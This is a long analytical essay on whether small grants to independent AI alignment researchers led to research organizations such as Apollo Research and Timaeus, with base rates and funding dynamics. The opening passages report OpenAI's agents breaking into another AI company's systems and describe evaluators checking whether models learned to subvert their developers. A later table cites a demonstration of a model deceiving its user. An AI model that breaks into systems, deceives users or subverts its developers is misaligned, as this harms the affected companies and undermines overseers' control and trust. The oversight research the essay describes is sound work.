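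Apollo has an obvious conflict of interest in this role, because the companies whose models it tests control its access to them, and some AI companies pay it for work. Its public record also depends heavily on OpenAI because of that company's share of the system cards. Hobbhahn recognized the conflict of interest at launch, when he wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover everything. Apollo later drew on commercial contracts as well as donations, which made it rely less on any one kind of funder but more on the companies it assessed.

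By 2026 Apollo thought that briefly testing a nearly finished model was no longer enough. In September it argued that such testing could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in the model's development. It called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the same access as employees. Apollo also warns in its governance papers that without deeper access, outside testers may soon be unable to verify companies' safety claims, which could undermine laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

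On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision partly to political pressure after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents. Six Apollo evaluators are to work inside OpenAI for four months. One person would need 24 months to do the same work, and OpenAI would have replaced the models long before then.

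The evaluators will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and access to its researchers.

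In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

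## How often do individual grants lead to a research organization?

Hobbhahn and Hoogland are easy to find because their organizations succeeded. Measuring how unusual they are requires looking at everyone who received similar grants. The best public record is Bergal and colleagues' list of LTFF grants from January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out 327 grants. The recipients have had at least three and a half years to start an organization, so one founded soon after the grant would have had time to pass the two-year mark used in this comparison.

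### Counting the alignment researchers

Most of the 327 grants paid for something other than alignment research, and many of these went to biosecurity, policy, forecasting, events and training. One funded a study of creatine and cognition, and another paid to store a copy of an alignment dataset in an Arctic archive for five years.

A grant counts if its public summary names the recipient and describes technical research on alignment, including interpretability, the theory of agents, and tools for alignment researchers. Grants that combine research with study also count. The count excludes grants for study alone, doctoral costs, equipment, travel, events, explanatory writing or AI policy. It also excludes grants for starting an organization, because they directly fund the outcome being measured.

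Seventy grants qualify under this rule. They total about $3.2 million, a quarter of what the fund recommended, and the median grant was about $26,000. The grants went to 71 named people, since some people received more than one (Max Kaufmann received three) and some shared a grant.

The count depends on which grants in the table are included. Eleven of the 70 summaries either mix research with study or mention only unspecified "work" on AI safety, and dropping them leaves 59. Adding the named people who received money for courses, doctorates, computers and career changes in technical AI safety brings the total to about 100.

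The table also has only roughly 260 rows, so about 65 of the 327 grants are missing. Most of these probably went to the 52 grantees who asked the fund not to report on them, and who received $1.41 million in total. Of the rows in the table, 69 are anonymous. At least 15 of those describe alignment research, including $120,000 for work on truthful AI and $80,000 for a year of full-time research, and nobody outside the fund can check what these people did next.

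The denominator also depends on how selective the funder is. The LTFF became stricter at the end of 2022, when money for such projects grew scarce. It estimated that 28% of its earlier grants that year would not have met the new standard. If a fund supports more unproven people, a smaller share of them will probably start organizations, even if the fund helps more founders in total.

### How many of them founded a research group?

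Hobbhahn is the clearest case among the 71, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi is another. In April 2023 the LTFF awarded Feuillade-Montixi $32,000 to spend four more months on his MATS project on how researchers can use language models to help them think. According to an archived MATS alumni page, he later co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for attacking AI models to expose their weaknesses. Two theorists on the list also started small research groups, Tamsin Leake with Orthogonal and Alex Altair with Dovetail.

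That makes four known founders out of 71, or about 6%. The true figure is probably higher, because a group of two or three people that lasted a year may have left little trace, and several people on a shared grant could have founded something together. Ten founders, or 14%, is a reasonable guess at the upper limit.

Far fewer groups scaled. Apollo is the only one from this list that clearly reached eight paid people and lasted two years, which is one grantee in 71. Timaeus is not counted because the table names none of its core members.

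One founder among 71 grantees is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If the 71 were a random sample of similar grantees, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to nearly 8%. If the anonymous rows include one more founder, the estimate would double. The count is still enough to show, at least roughly, that alignment researchers on stipends don't normally end up running an organization.

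### Founders among MATS alumni

A second base rate, from MATS, is higher. In its call for autumn 2026 fellows, MATS reported that 10% of its 527 alumni (about 53 people) had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. It also counted more than 30 initiatives founded by alumni. If both figures cover the same organizations, each had between one and two MATS founders on average.

MATS uses "startup" broadly. An earlier call, for summer 2026, gave the same 10% for 446 fellows, and MATS named Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs as examples. Timaeus was a non-profit project with a fiscal sponsor, while Theorem is a venture-backed company. Neither call gives the size of the organizations, so the 10% is comparable to the 6–14% of LTFF grantees who founded a group of any size, not to the one in 71 whose group scaled.

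The MATS figure could be too high or too low. It counts only active startups, which leaves out founders whose organizations closed. Many alumni also finished recently and have had little time to found anything.

Some MATS scholars have also held LTFF grants. Six of the 70 LTFF grants were explicitly for continuing work started at MATS, and Hobbhahn also went through the programme. But many MATS scholars never held an LTFF grant, and some of the grantees were already established. Turner, for example, has been a MATS mentor. MATS also gives its scholars mentors, housing and colleagues, which a stipend does not.

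MATS is also more selective than the LTFF. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, said in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The LTFF approved 37% of its applications. Given this stricter selection, one would expect more founders among MATS scholars than among LTFF grantees even if the programme itself had no effect.

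Some researchers are also more likely than others to want to found an organization. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode with Kidd, the host describes three types of researcher that MATS has identified. "Connectors" define new agendas and often found organizations, "Iterators" develop an agenda through experiments, and "Amplifiers" help research teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted Iterators. If an Iterator spends six months on experiments and then joins a good team, that is about the best result the funder could hope for.

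Kidd still thinks the field produces too few founders. *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes this to the higher status and pay of research jobs and to grantmakers sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of new groups. Kidd, who is a founder himself, acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest. One commenter replied that encouraging young people to start AI safety organizations would mostly produce firms that sell training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such firms, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety.

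MATS has since added a track for founders to its autumn 2026 programme. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says the field has more promising ideas than managers to lead them, and that money is growing faster than organizations can spend it. If the track works, the share of founders among MATS alumni will rise, and that share will be an even poorer guide to how often an ordinary research stipend leads to a new organization.

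### Where the other researchers went

The LTFF's table doesn't show what grantees did after their awards. The fullest breakdown of later careers comes from MATS's spring 2024 extension, in which 36 scholars continued their research after the main programme. Five months after it ended, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organizations, 6% were building their skills in industry and 17% had not found work. One scholar had co-founded an organization.

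For this cohort, independent research was the most common next step, and founding a group was one of the least common. But five months is a short time, and someone who was independent in December 2024 may have founded a group since.

The same range of outcomes appears among LTFF grantees, although nobody can put percentages on it from the public record:

- **A group with its own alignment agenda.** Hobbhahn's Apollo is the only large one.
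- **Another kind of organization.** Robert Long, whose workshop on AI consciousness the fund supported, went on to found a group that studies AI welfare.
- **A job.** Bushnaq and Rusheb Shah joined Apollo, Liam Carroll joined Timaeus, and Bloom went to a government institute.
- **More independent work.** The theorist Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 in 2023 to cover half of a two-year stipend, after a similar grant in 2020.
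- **Leaving the field.** These people are the hardest to trace, since they have little reason to tell a former funder or write about it.

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. The other 20% includes people who left the field, but perhaps also people who are studying or looking for a job.

Most of the grantees who ended up at Apollo and Timaeus were employees, not founders. A count of founders leaves them out, but their jobs also matter for judging the grants.

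### Four grants that led somewhere else

#### Leap Laboratories

Jessica Rumbelow had a PhD and several publications on interpretability when she applied for the LTFF's $195,000 seed grant. At MATS, she and Matthew Watkins had found anomalous tokens, strings of text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made language models behave strangely. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application, said this work was his main reason for supporting it. He liked that other people could easily verify and repeat such findings.

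The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* describes a plan to fund long-term research by selling commercial applications. At its launch, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and return a human-understandable explanation of what the model had learned.

Leap later used the same techniques to learn about crops and materials, rather than about the models themselves. *The Discovery Engine*, a paper from the company, presents a system that trains a model on a scientific dataset and then uses interpretability to identify the patterns the model has learned. According to a company profile from The AI Conference, Leap chose crop biology because it is a large market and easier to enter than drug development, which uses similar data. In materials science, Leap chose to start with energy.

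Leap is a real organization that grew out of alignment research, and that profile still lists its founder as its leader, but its main product no longer serves an alignment agenda. This shift was likely under the original plan, which depended on customers who may care more about their own data than about the safety of AI models. Leap's current position is less clear than the other three organizations'. MATS still named it among its alumni's startups when recruiting for summer 2026, with applications closing that January.

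#### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia began as a game about the insides of AI models. Its first outside funding was $2,500 through Manifund in July 2023. It later became open-source software that lets researchers look up and explore the features others have found in a model. It also received later funding from the LTFF, SFF, AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

Manifund said in 2026 that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use Neuronpedia. That is an unusually large effect for $2,500, although later funders presumably paid for most of the software. Neuronpedia is not on the list of scaled research groups because its users bring their own research questions. It can influence hundreds of studies without directing any of them.

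#### Joseph Bloom

Bloom received $25,000 from Manifund in the same month that Neuronpedia received its grant. The grants were separate, but Bloom and Neuronpedia later built tools together. His SAE Lens library helps researchers train and study sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. The project with Google DeepMind was Gemma Scope, a public collection of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

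The $75,000 he received from the LTFF and Manifund may have supported him while he became employable, though he might have found another route. He now has a leading role at the UK's AI Security Institute, a large organization that he did not have to raise money for.

#### Eleos AI

Long's case comes closest to the path Timaeus and Apollo took. In April 2023 the LTFF approved $10,840 for a workshop to apply scientific theories of consciousness to current AI systems. The $7,200 from Manifund followed that October. Joel Becker, the regrantor who chose the grant, thought it absurd that one of the world's leading experts on AI consciousness was unsure whether to even ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models.

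About a year later Long founded Eleos AI. According to Manifund, it has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluation that a developer officially commissioned for a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eleos was still active in the autumn of 2026. MATS lists it as a non-profit that offers to mentor fellows, and it was looking for generalists to run events and support its research, communications and operations.

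Eleos studies whether AI systems have interests of their own that people should take into account. This comparison excludes it because that subject is different from alignment. It otherwise fits well, since a named researcher received a small grant and then founded an organization to continue the same work. Under a wider definition of the field, and if its team is large enough, Eleos would be a third clear case and the one with the smallest first grants.

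### What lists of the best grants leave out

Three of these four stories are well known partly because Manifund tells them to donors. Manifund had an AI tool rank its past regrants by how they turned out, then presented the first five and the eighth as its "top hits". These included Timaeus, Long, Bloom with Neuronpedia, Apollo, a dataset of questions for measuring whether AI models know how to make dangerous weapons, and ChinaTalk, a media organization that has grown to five full-time staff.

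The grants behind these hits total about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting up to then. They show that small grants sometimes precede large successes, but they don't show how often, because the list leaves out the other 86% of the money. Estimating a success rate from the hits alone would introduce survivorship bias.

Hobbhahn and Rumbelow are two names among nearly two hundred public entries in the LTFF's full table. Their grants are also among the 12 past grants that the LTFF's grantmakers displayed on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Grants* page when they launched that fund. A visitor who saw only that page might conclude that one grant in six leads to a new research organization.

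| Record | Who is on it | How they got there | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal and colleagues | 71 alignment researchers with LTFF grants | Everyone named who fits the counting rule | Four known, perhaps up to ten (6–14%) |
| MATS | 527 alumni | Everyone who took part | 10%, active startups only |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | 12 past grants | Grantmakers picked them for display | Two (17%) |
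| Manifund | Six "top hits" | Ranked by results | Five of the six involve an organization or lasting project, some of which already existed |

Surveys can overstate success when successful people are more likely to reply. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey from MATS, which warned in its analysis that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Four of them belonged to the spring 2024 extension, and all four worked at an AI safety organization and had received funding since MATS. The programme's earlier review of that cohort of 36 had found 17% without work. Some of them will have found jobs since then, and the survey may use a wider definition of a safety organization, but four replies are not enough to judge how the other 32 people's careers went.

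Selection also makes it harder to learn why founders succeed. Hobbhahn held an LTFF stipend, but so did about 70 other alignment researchers, and almost none of them built an organization of Apollo's size. The stipend may have been necessary for him, but it can't explain the difference between him and them. Explaining it would require comparing founders with similar grantees who never founded anything, and a list of top hits leaves those grantees out. Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its regrants, so an outsider could trace every recipient and calculate how often regrants lead to research organizations, which Manifund's list of hits doesn't show.

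## Why did other independent researchers stay alone or in small groups?

Some grantees had research agendas as ambitious as Hobbhahn's or Hoogland's but never led a team of eight. Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents. Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way the human brain does. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small group of theorists. The theorists John Wentworth and Alex Altair also worked on LTFF stipends.

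All five had impressed at least one funder and kept going afterwards, so they are not typical grantees. Staying small was not a failure, since a theorist who proves useful theorems with one colleague may do more for alignment than someone who manages 20 people.

### A theory that few people could help with

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn about the world and act to reach goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions, instead of relying only on tests of particular models.

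Kosoy's "learning-theoretic" agenda builds on the mathematics of how much data and computing a learner needs. Her *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes three main areas of work. One, compositional learning theory, studies how algorithms exploit the world's being built from recurring parts, which could let them learn from exponentially less data. Another covers metacognitive agents, systems that reason about their own reasoning and have to avoid traps, which are mistakes they cannot undo.

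Her remaining area, the theory of several agents interacting, is meant to fill a gap in ordinary learning theory. A standard learner starts with a set of possible worlds and assumes that the real one is among them. That assumption usually fails if the world contains another agent as complex as the learner, because the learner cannot hold a complete model of something as complicated as itself. Kosoy's group uses a framework called infra-Bayesianism, which lets a learner describe only part of the world and plan for the worst case in the rest.

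The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 in November 2020. Habryka, who evaluated the application, admitted in the fund's *November 2020* (2020) report that he did not fully understand the agenda. He relied mainly on references, including strongly positive ones from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on the theory of AI risk. Almost all the researchers he consulted thought Kosoy's direction was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising in the field. He was more excited about this grant than any other he recommended in that round.

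When the fund supported her again in 2023, MIRI matched its contribution. Habryka wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he had still not found anyone who could explain the work to him in a reasonably straightforward way. He guessed that the work's main benefit would be to expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works.

Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), whose only other member is Alex Appel. In an undated proposal on Manifund, she asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, but the proposal raised nothing. The group had spent about $400,000 in the year before the proposal. That money came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and SFF, and the MIRI and LTFF grants went to Kosoy personally.

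That does not prove nobody would pay for a third person, since Kosoy may have applied elsewhere. But hiring would have added a large cost to a budget that already depended on five sources, one of which, the LTFF, is now closing.

Recruitment was an obstacle as well as money. When Kosoy listed the ways the project could fail, the first two were that the group might not find a suitable researcher and that it might hire someone who turned out not to be skilled enough. Preparing to study the agenda also takes time. In July 2022, the LTFF gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to learn infra-Bayesianism before starting at MATS.

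Kosoy has tried to make the subject easier to enter. She has mentored newcomers through MATS (MATS, *Agent Foundations*) and explained her aims to beginners in an interview with Petillo (*Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*). According to her profile on an alignment forum, she released video lectures in October 2024 and asked in February 2025 who would be interested in a mentorship programme. She is also doing a PhD at the Technion in Israel, where her research is the same as her work for CORAL.

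So Kosoy did not choose to work alone, and her three areas had enough work for more than two people. She lacked people who could start without long training, and enough money to train others. Timaeus also had an unfamiliar mathematical theory, but its first research assistants could run experiments on trained models. An agenda that consists mostly of definitions and proofs has fewer jobs of that kind.

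The size of the first grant does not explain the difference either. In the same 2020 round, Lee Sharkey received $44,668, less than half of Kosoy's grant, to spend the year before his PhD looking for ways to monitor the internal processes of AI agents while they run. He later joined Apollo's starting team.

### A researcher with a patron

Byrnes was a physicist in Boston who wrote about AI safety in his spare time outside work and raising his children. He announced that he had received a grant to do this research full-time for a year. The money came from Beth Barnes and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one, drawn at random, decides where it goes.

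Byrnes dates this funding to 2021–2022 in *My AGI safety research* (2024) and thanks Barnes for helping him get started. The Astera Institute and the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb have supported him since August 2022, but he still sets his own research plans.

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns much as the human brain does. He wants to work out in advance how to give such a system good motives, partly by studying how people come to care about one another.

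Byrnes's theory divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex, builds all of a person's concepts from scratch. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives such as the aversion to pain. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of those drives is the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour so that it can learn. Engineers who build brain-like AGI will have to write one, and he hopes they will find a safe design in the published literature.

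Social drives are hard to explain in this framework because evolution could not label a person's concepts in advance. People have to learn what it means when a friend says that someone else likes them, yet that learned thought can immediately trigger an inborn reaction. By the end of 2024, Byrnes had sketched how the brain might link such thoughts to inborn reactions in the cases of compassion, spite and the wish to be liked. He considered the sketch a big step forward, although many details were still hazy.

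He spent 2025 trying to turn the neuroscience into a plan for alignment, and progress was much slower. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two approaches, and he thinks both have severe problems. Developers could plant good desires in an AGI, but it might lose or reinterpret them as it kept learning. They could also give it something like human social instincts, but Byrnes worries that those instincts lead to good behaviour only in beings that think at human speed and live in a society where nobody is too powerful.

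Progress was slow partly because there was little evidence to work with. Neuroscientists have published many experiments that bear on his questions about the brain, but nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it does not exist yet. This also makes it harder to build a team, since a founder cannot give a new assistant a model and a list of tests.

Byrnes's ideas also took a long time to explain. In late 2021 he was writing a technical post when he realized it depended on concepts and terms that nobody else would know. The background section grew into a series of 15 posts, which took up nearly all his working time until May 2022. Readers later wanted to cite the series in papers, so in 2025 he released it as a 200-page document.

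Byrnes has one named coworker, Seth Herd, and many other people comment on his drafts. In 2025, Herd found a critical mistake in one draft, which led Byrnes to rethink and completely rewrite it. Several of the other readers he thanks, including Charlie Steiner, Jeremy Gillen and Simon Skade, had received LTFF stipends for their own alignment work. Byrnes therefore gets some of the criticism a research group would provide, without having to pay or manage anyone.

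Byrnes's plans for 2025 and 2026 do not include hiring. He also finds outreach and field-building stressful, and does not think he is especially good at them. When he stopped concentrating on neuroscience, he published part of his to-do list in case readers wanted to work on the problems. In September 2022 the LTFF gave Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 for a year-long project to reverse-engineer human social instincts using Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI.

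Astera's support may have mattered as much as Byrnes's preferences. Hoogland needed an organization to pay his colleagues, but Byrnes already had an income and could pursue his agenda without founding one.

### A group that wanted to grow

Leake intended to build a team. In February 2023 the LTFF gave Leake $30,000 for six months of independent research on formal alignment and agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Leake then announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit for the same kind of work.

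Orthogonal aimed to define a goal in mathematics so precisely that even a superintelligent AI could pursue it safely. Its main proposal was QACI. Leake and Julia Persson worked out a mathematical version of it at Orthogonal, according to a list of Leake's posts.

The launch announcement mentioned several researchers who intended to work full-time and several more who were considering it. Leake also wanted to run a fellowship as a trial period for future colleagues, and to find people for engineering, management and operations. All of this depended on raising enough money.

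Orthogonal stayed small despite receiving a larger award than Timaeus, which grew past eight people. Under the rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grant table, Orthogonal's award from SFF and Lightspeed comes to $713,000, which is $257,600 more than Timaeus's award in the same round. Both groups used Ashgro as their receiving charity.

Orthogonal's award was still too small to fund a group that this comparison counts as scaled. At $100,000 per person per year, it would have paid for eight people for less than 11 months, and two years would have cost $1.6 million. Timaeus also started with too little money for such a group, but later raised more. A shortage of money could therefore explain why Orthogonal did not keep a large team, but not why it grew less than Timaeus at first.

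Orthogonal's research may have been harder to share. Leake asked people who wanted to join to learn the agenda first, but also described unlisted posts as a reasonable default for publishing, because some results might help developers make AI more capable. Orthogonal did publish its general framework and the mathematics of QACI, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn an unusual theory before they apply to join.

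Alex Altair, the founder of Dovetail, took a similar route. Also in February 2023, the LTFF gave him $8,000 to develop a framework for optimisation, the process by which a system pushes the world towards particular outcomes.

### An idea that spread without a large team

Wentworth influenced other researchers while working on a personal stipend. The LTFF's grantmakers know him best for the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea about why people and AI systems might come to use the same concepts.

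People remember a tree as a short summary, such as its kind, height and position, rather than as billions of separate cells, because the other details rarely affect anything far away. Such a summary is called an abstraction. Wentworth hypothesizes that many of the abstractions people use reflect the structure of the world rather than quirks of the human mind, so trained AI models would tend to learn similar ones.

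If Wentworth is right, researchers could look for familiar concepts inside a model and would have a better chance of understanding it. He also argued in the post "Alignment By Default" that a model might learn the concepts people use for what they want and end up aligned without much special effort. He thought the chance of this was too large to ignore, but he did not argue that developers should count on it.

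In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. According to the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of its six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, and one of the other two did not score it. The fund credited Wentworth with influencing leading AI safety researchers. Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, expected the work to reveal a good deal about how models use abstractions, but not to change his mind much about whether alignment by default would happen.

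In September 2022 the fund gave Wentworth another $180,000 for a year's research on applying natural abstraction. He was also one of seven mentors at MATS when the LTFF first funded the programme. Later, his reference helped persuade Larsen to support four MATS researchers who wanted to detect dishonesty in advanced AI systems. The four researchers received $167,480.

Most of this evidence of Wentworth's influence comes from people who had decided to fund him, and the hypothesis was still a conjecture when they praised it. Even so, he affected what other people worked on without employing them.

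### Four possible reasons for staying small

A researcher might stay alone because they dislike managing people, lack money, do work that is hard to divide, or believe the work goes better without a team. These reasons overlap, and founders have an incentive to emphasize the lack of money when they are asking for funding.

There is little evidence that a dislike of management kept these groups small. Kosoy wanted to hire and train someone, and Leake was looking for researchers and managers. Byrnes's discomfort with outreach is the closest thing to such evidence, but it does not mean that he would dislike supervising a colleague.

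A lack of money probably mattered for Kosoy, who had a specific position to fill and received nothing towards it from Manifund's donors. It is less convincing as a full explanation for Orthogonal, which received more funding than Timaeus in 2023. Steady funding may even have reduced Byrnes's need to found an organization.

The explanation that best fits all three cases is that the work was hard to divide, although none of the three researchers puts it quite that way. Kosoy was worried about finding someone skilled enough, Byrnes had to write what amounts to a textbook before others could follow him, and Leake expected applicants to learn an unusual theory. In each case, a new colleague would have needed a lot of preparation before taking over part of the research. Timaeus and Apollo also had difficult ideas, but they had experiments and software that a capable newcomer could start on sooner.

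Only Byrnes partly fits the explanation that these researchers preferred to work alone. He organizes his research around his own questions but depends on other people to find his mistakes.

Funders also influenced the choice. In the same 2021 report, Hubinger argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they can pursue ideas that others find unpromising. Grants under that policy are meant to let people keep working on personal stipends.

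Gleave, also a fund manager at the time, was more cautious. He set a high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi to spend a year on alignment. Shimi had finished a PhD, spoke to Hubinger for about an hour a week and hoped to join an organization eventually.

Some grantees joined an existing organization. Felix Hofstätter received $25,383 from the LTFF in November 2022 for six months of research on how AI might manipulate people, and he later appeared on Apollo Research's staff list. A job can provide colleagues and a salary without the work of starting an organization, if the researcher's interests match an existing group's. Few employers were pursuing the agendas that Kosoy, Byrnes and Leake had, so that option was less useful to them.

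In the table below, Leake and Hobbhahn start with almost identical stipends, which again suggests that the first grant had little to do with the size of the later group. The groups differ more in how many people were ready to start together and whether they soon had results that someone outside their specialty could check. The table omits Wentworth and Altair because the LTFF's records list their stipends but not the size of any team.

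| Researcher or group | First research grant | Team at launch | Early result that others could check | Largest known team | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (CORAL) | $100,000 from the LTFF, November 2020 | Not stated | Mathematical papers, which require specialist knowledge | Two | Long-Term Future Fund; Kosoy |
| Byrnes | One year of funding from Barnes and a donor lottery, about 2021 | Byrnes alone | No experiment; a 15-part explanation of his ideas in 2022 | Byrnes and one named coworker | Byrnes; *My AGI safety research* |
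| Leake (Orthogonal) | $30,000 from the LTFF, February 2023 | Leake and several researchers who intended to join | A mathematical version of QACI, but no experiment | At least two | Bergal and colleagues; Leake |
| Timaeus | $144,650 through Manifund, shared by the team, 2023 | Three core members, with Murfet as a close collaborator | Estimates of the complexity of small models, 2023 | Roughly 10 to 20 | Manifund; Timaeus; Hsu |
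| Apollo Research | $30,103 from the LTFF to Hobbhahn, February 2022 | Eight named | Demonstration of a model deceiving its user, November 2023 | At least 21 | Bergal and colleagues; Hobbhahn; Apollo Research |

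## How much did early funding matter?

The size of a first grant explains little by itself. Even a small grant can let people start sooner and let someone who knows the applicant act on that knowledge. It can also show later funders that an informed person was willing to pay.

### Starting sooner

Hoogland's team received the regrantors' money in August 2023 and SFF's larger grant that autumn. Hoogland told Richardson that the early money let the team start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". The dates support this, since the grants came a few months apart. In between, the team held its Amsterdam workshop and launched Timaeus.

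It is less clear how much of the research would have been delayed without early funding. The team published its agenda before it had any research funding, so some of the work was already going ahead without it.

Manifund argues that a few months matter a great deal. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company leads by only three months when it fully automates AI research. But a three-month gain in 2023 lasts only if everything that follows also happens three months sooner. Timaeus's growth depended on when larger funders made their decisions, and in 2024 it could not fund most of what it had planned, so it may have lost part of its head start.

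The first grant was also small per person. Split between four people over six months, $145,000 is about $6,000 per person per month, or about $8,000 for each of the other three if Murfet lived on his university salary. Timaeus had roughly $2.5 million for 2025, and at that rate of spending the first grant would have lasted about three weeks. The 2025 money comes to between $210,000 and $310,000 per person per year, depending on whether Timaeus employed twelve people or eight. All these per-person amounts had to cover computing, travel and other costs as well as salaries.

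The Manifund money paid for a trial by people willing to work half a year for low pay, but an organization needed much more. Apollo told donors on Manifund that having more than ten months of runway made planning much easier. It also helped with hiring experienced people, who are often reluctant to join a group that might soon run out of money.

Even Apollo's initial funding of about $2.2 million was modest for an alignment lab. Apollo pointed out that Redwood Research, another non-profit lab, had started with $10 million and received $10 million more a year later.

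### Acting on private knowledge

Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about him that were not in the proposal. Richardson considers this the ideal use of regranting, because a donor who trusts Hubinger also benefits from what he knows about other people.

By the summer of 2023, though, much about this team was public. It had run a summit and published its agenda, which Kosoy and Wentworth had both endorsed. Richardson, who did not feel able to judge the research directly, gave weight to those endorsements as well as to the regrantors' views. Hubinger's private knowledge may have made the decision quicker and more confident, but other funders had enough public information to make the same decision.

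Private knowledge probably mattered less for Apollo. Hubinger had mentored Hobbhahn too, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already committed about $2 million when the regrantors funded it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls the Apollo grant "less exciting" than some of the others for this reason.

Testing a mentor's judgement would also require knowing which other former students Hubinger turned down and what became of them.

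### Persuading later funders

Hoogland was also "pretty sure" that the public record of the grant played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Manifund likewise wrote that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF.

Hoogland was speaking to a funder that had supported him, and Manifund was making the case for its own programme. Richardson also wrote for Manifund, but he concluded that Timaeus would probably, though not certainly, have received the later money anyway. He described his post as "low-confidence hot takes", but his conclusion deserves some extra weight because it made his employer's grant look less important.

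The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its Manifund proposal, so the Manifund grant did not prompt that application. The grant could have affected how SFF's evaluators judged the application or how much money they recommended, but they have not published their reasons.

Funders' expectations of one another can also reduce a group's funding. Apollo reported that enthusiasm for its work had led several funders to assume someone else had already covered its needs, or to give less because they expected others to give more. Manifund calls this "funder chicken," where each funder waits for another to pay, hoping to save its own money.

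A funder's silence can do similar damage. A comment under *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the closing notice of a charity that helped people working in the field, describes a donor who could have funded the charity for a year. The donor hesitated, mainly because the LTFF had not yet decided on the charity's application, and suspected that the LTFF knew of some problem.

One proposed remedy is for large funders to repay small ones. A commenter on Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) imagined a group that gets $50,000 from a small funder and then $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, and suggested that $50,000 of the larger grant go back to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support the projects they expected a larger funder to like.

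### Did the first grant return 53 times its value?

In the same post, Manifund estimated the return that Timaeus's early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Resolution, the organization that Timaeus merged into, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023.

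The calculation treats each year's donations as one investment round and assumes that every round sells the same fraction of the organization, *f*. An organization that raises an amount *R* by selling a fraction *f* of itself is worth *R* ÷ *f*. The return is the later value divided by the earlier one, so *f* cancels out:

($32,000,000 ÷ *f*) ÷ ($599,700 ÷ *f*) ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting. But the 20% is a guess. Manifund estimated that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, then chose a lower share because much of the credit might belong to Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution.

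| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Amount credited | Return | Value of the $143,000 in regrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | 13x | $1.9 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53x | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 133x | $19.1 million |

The claim that this one grant would pay for the whole programme holds only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

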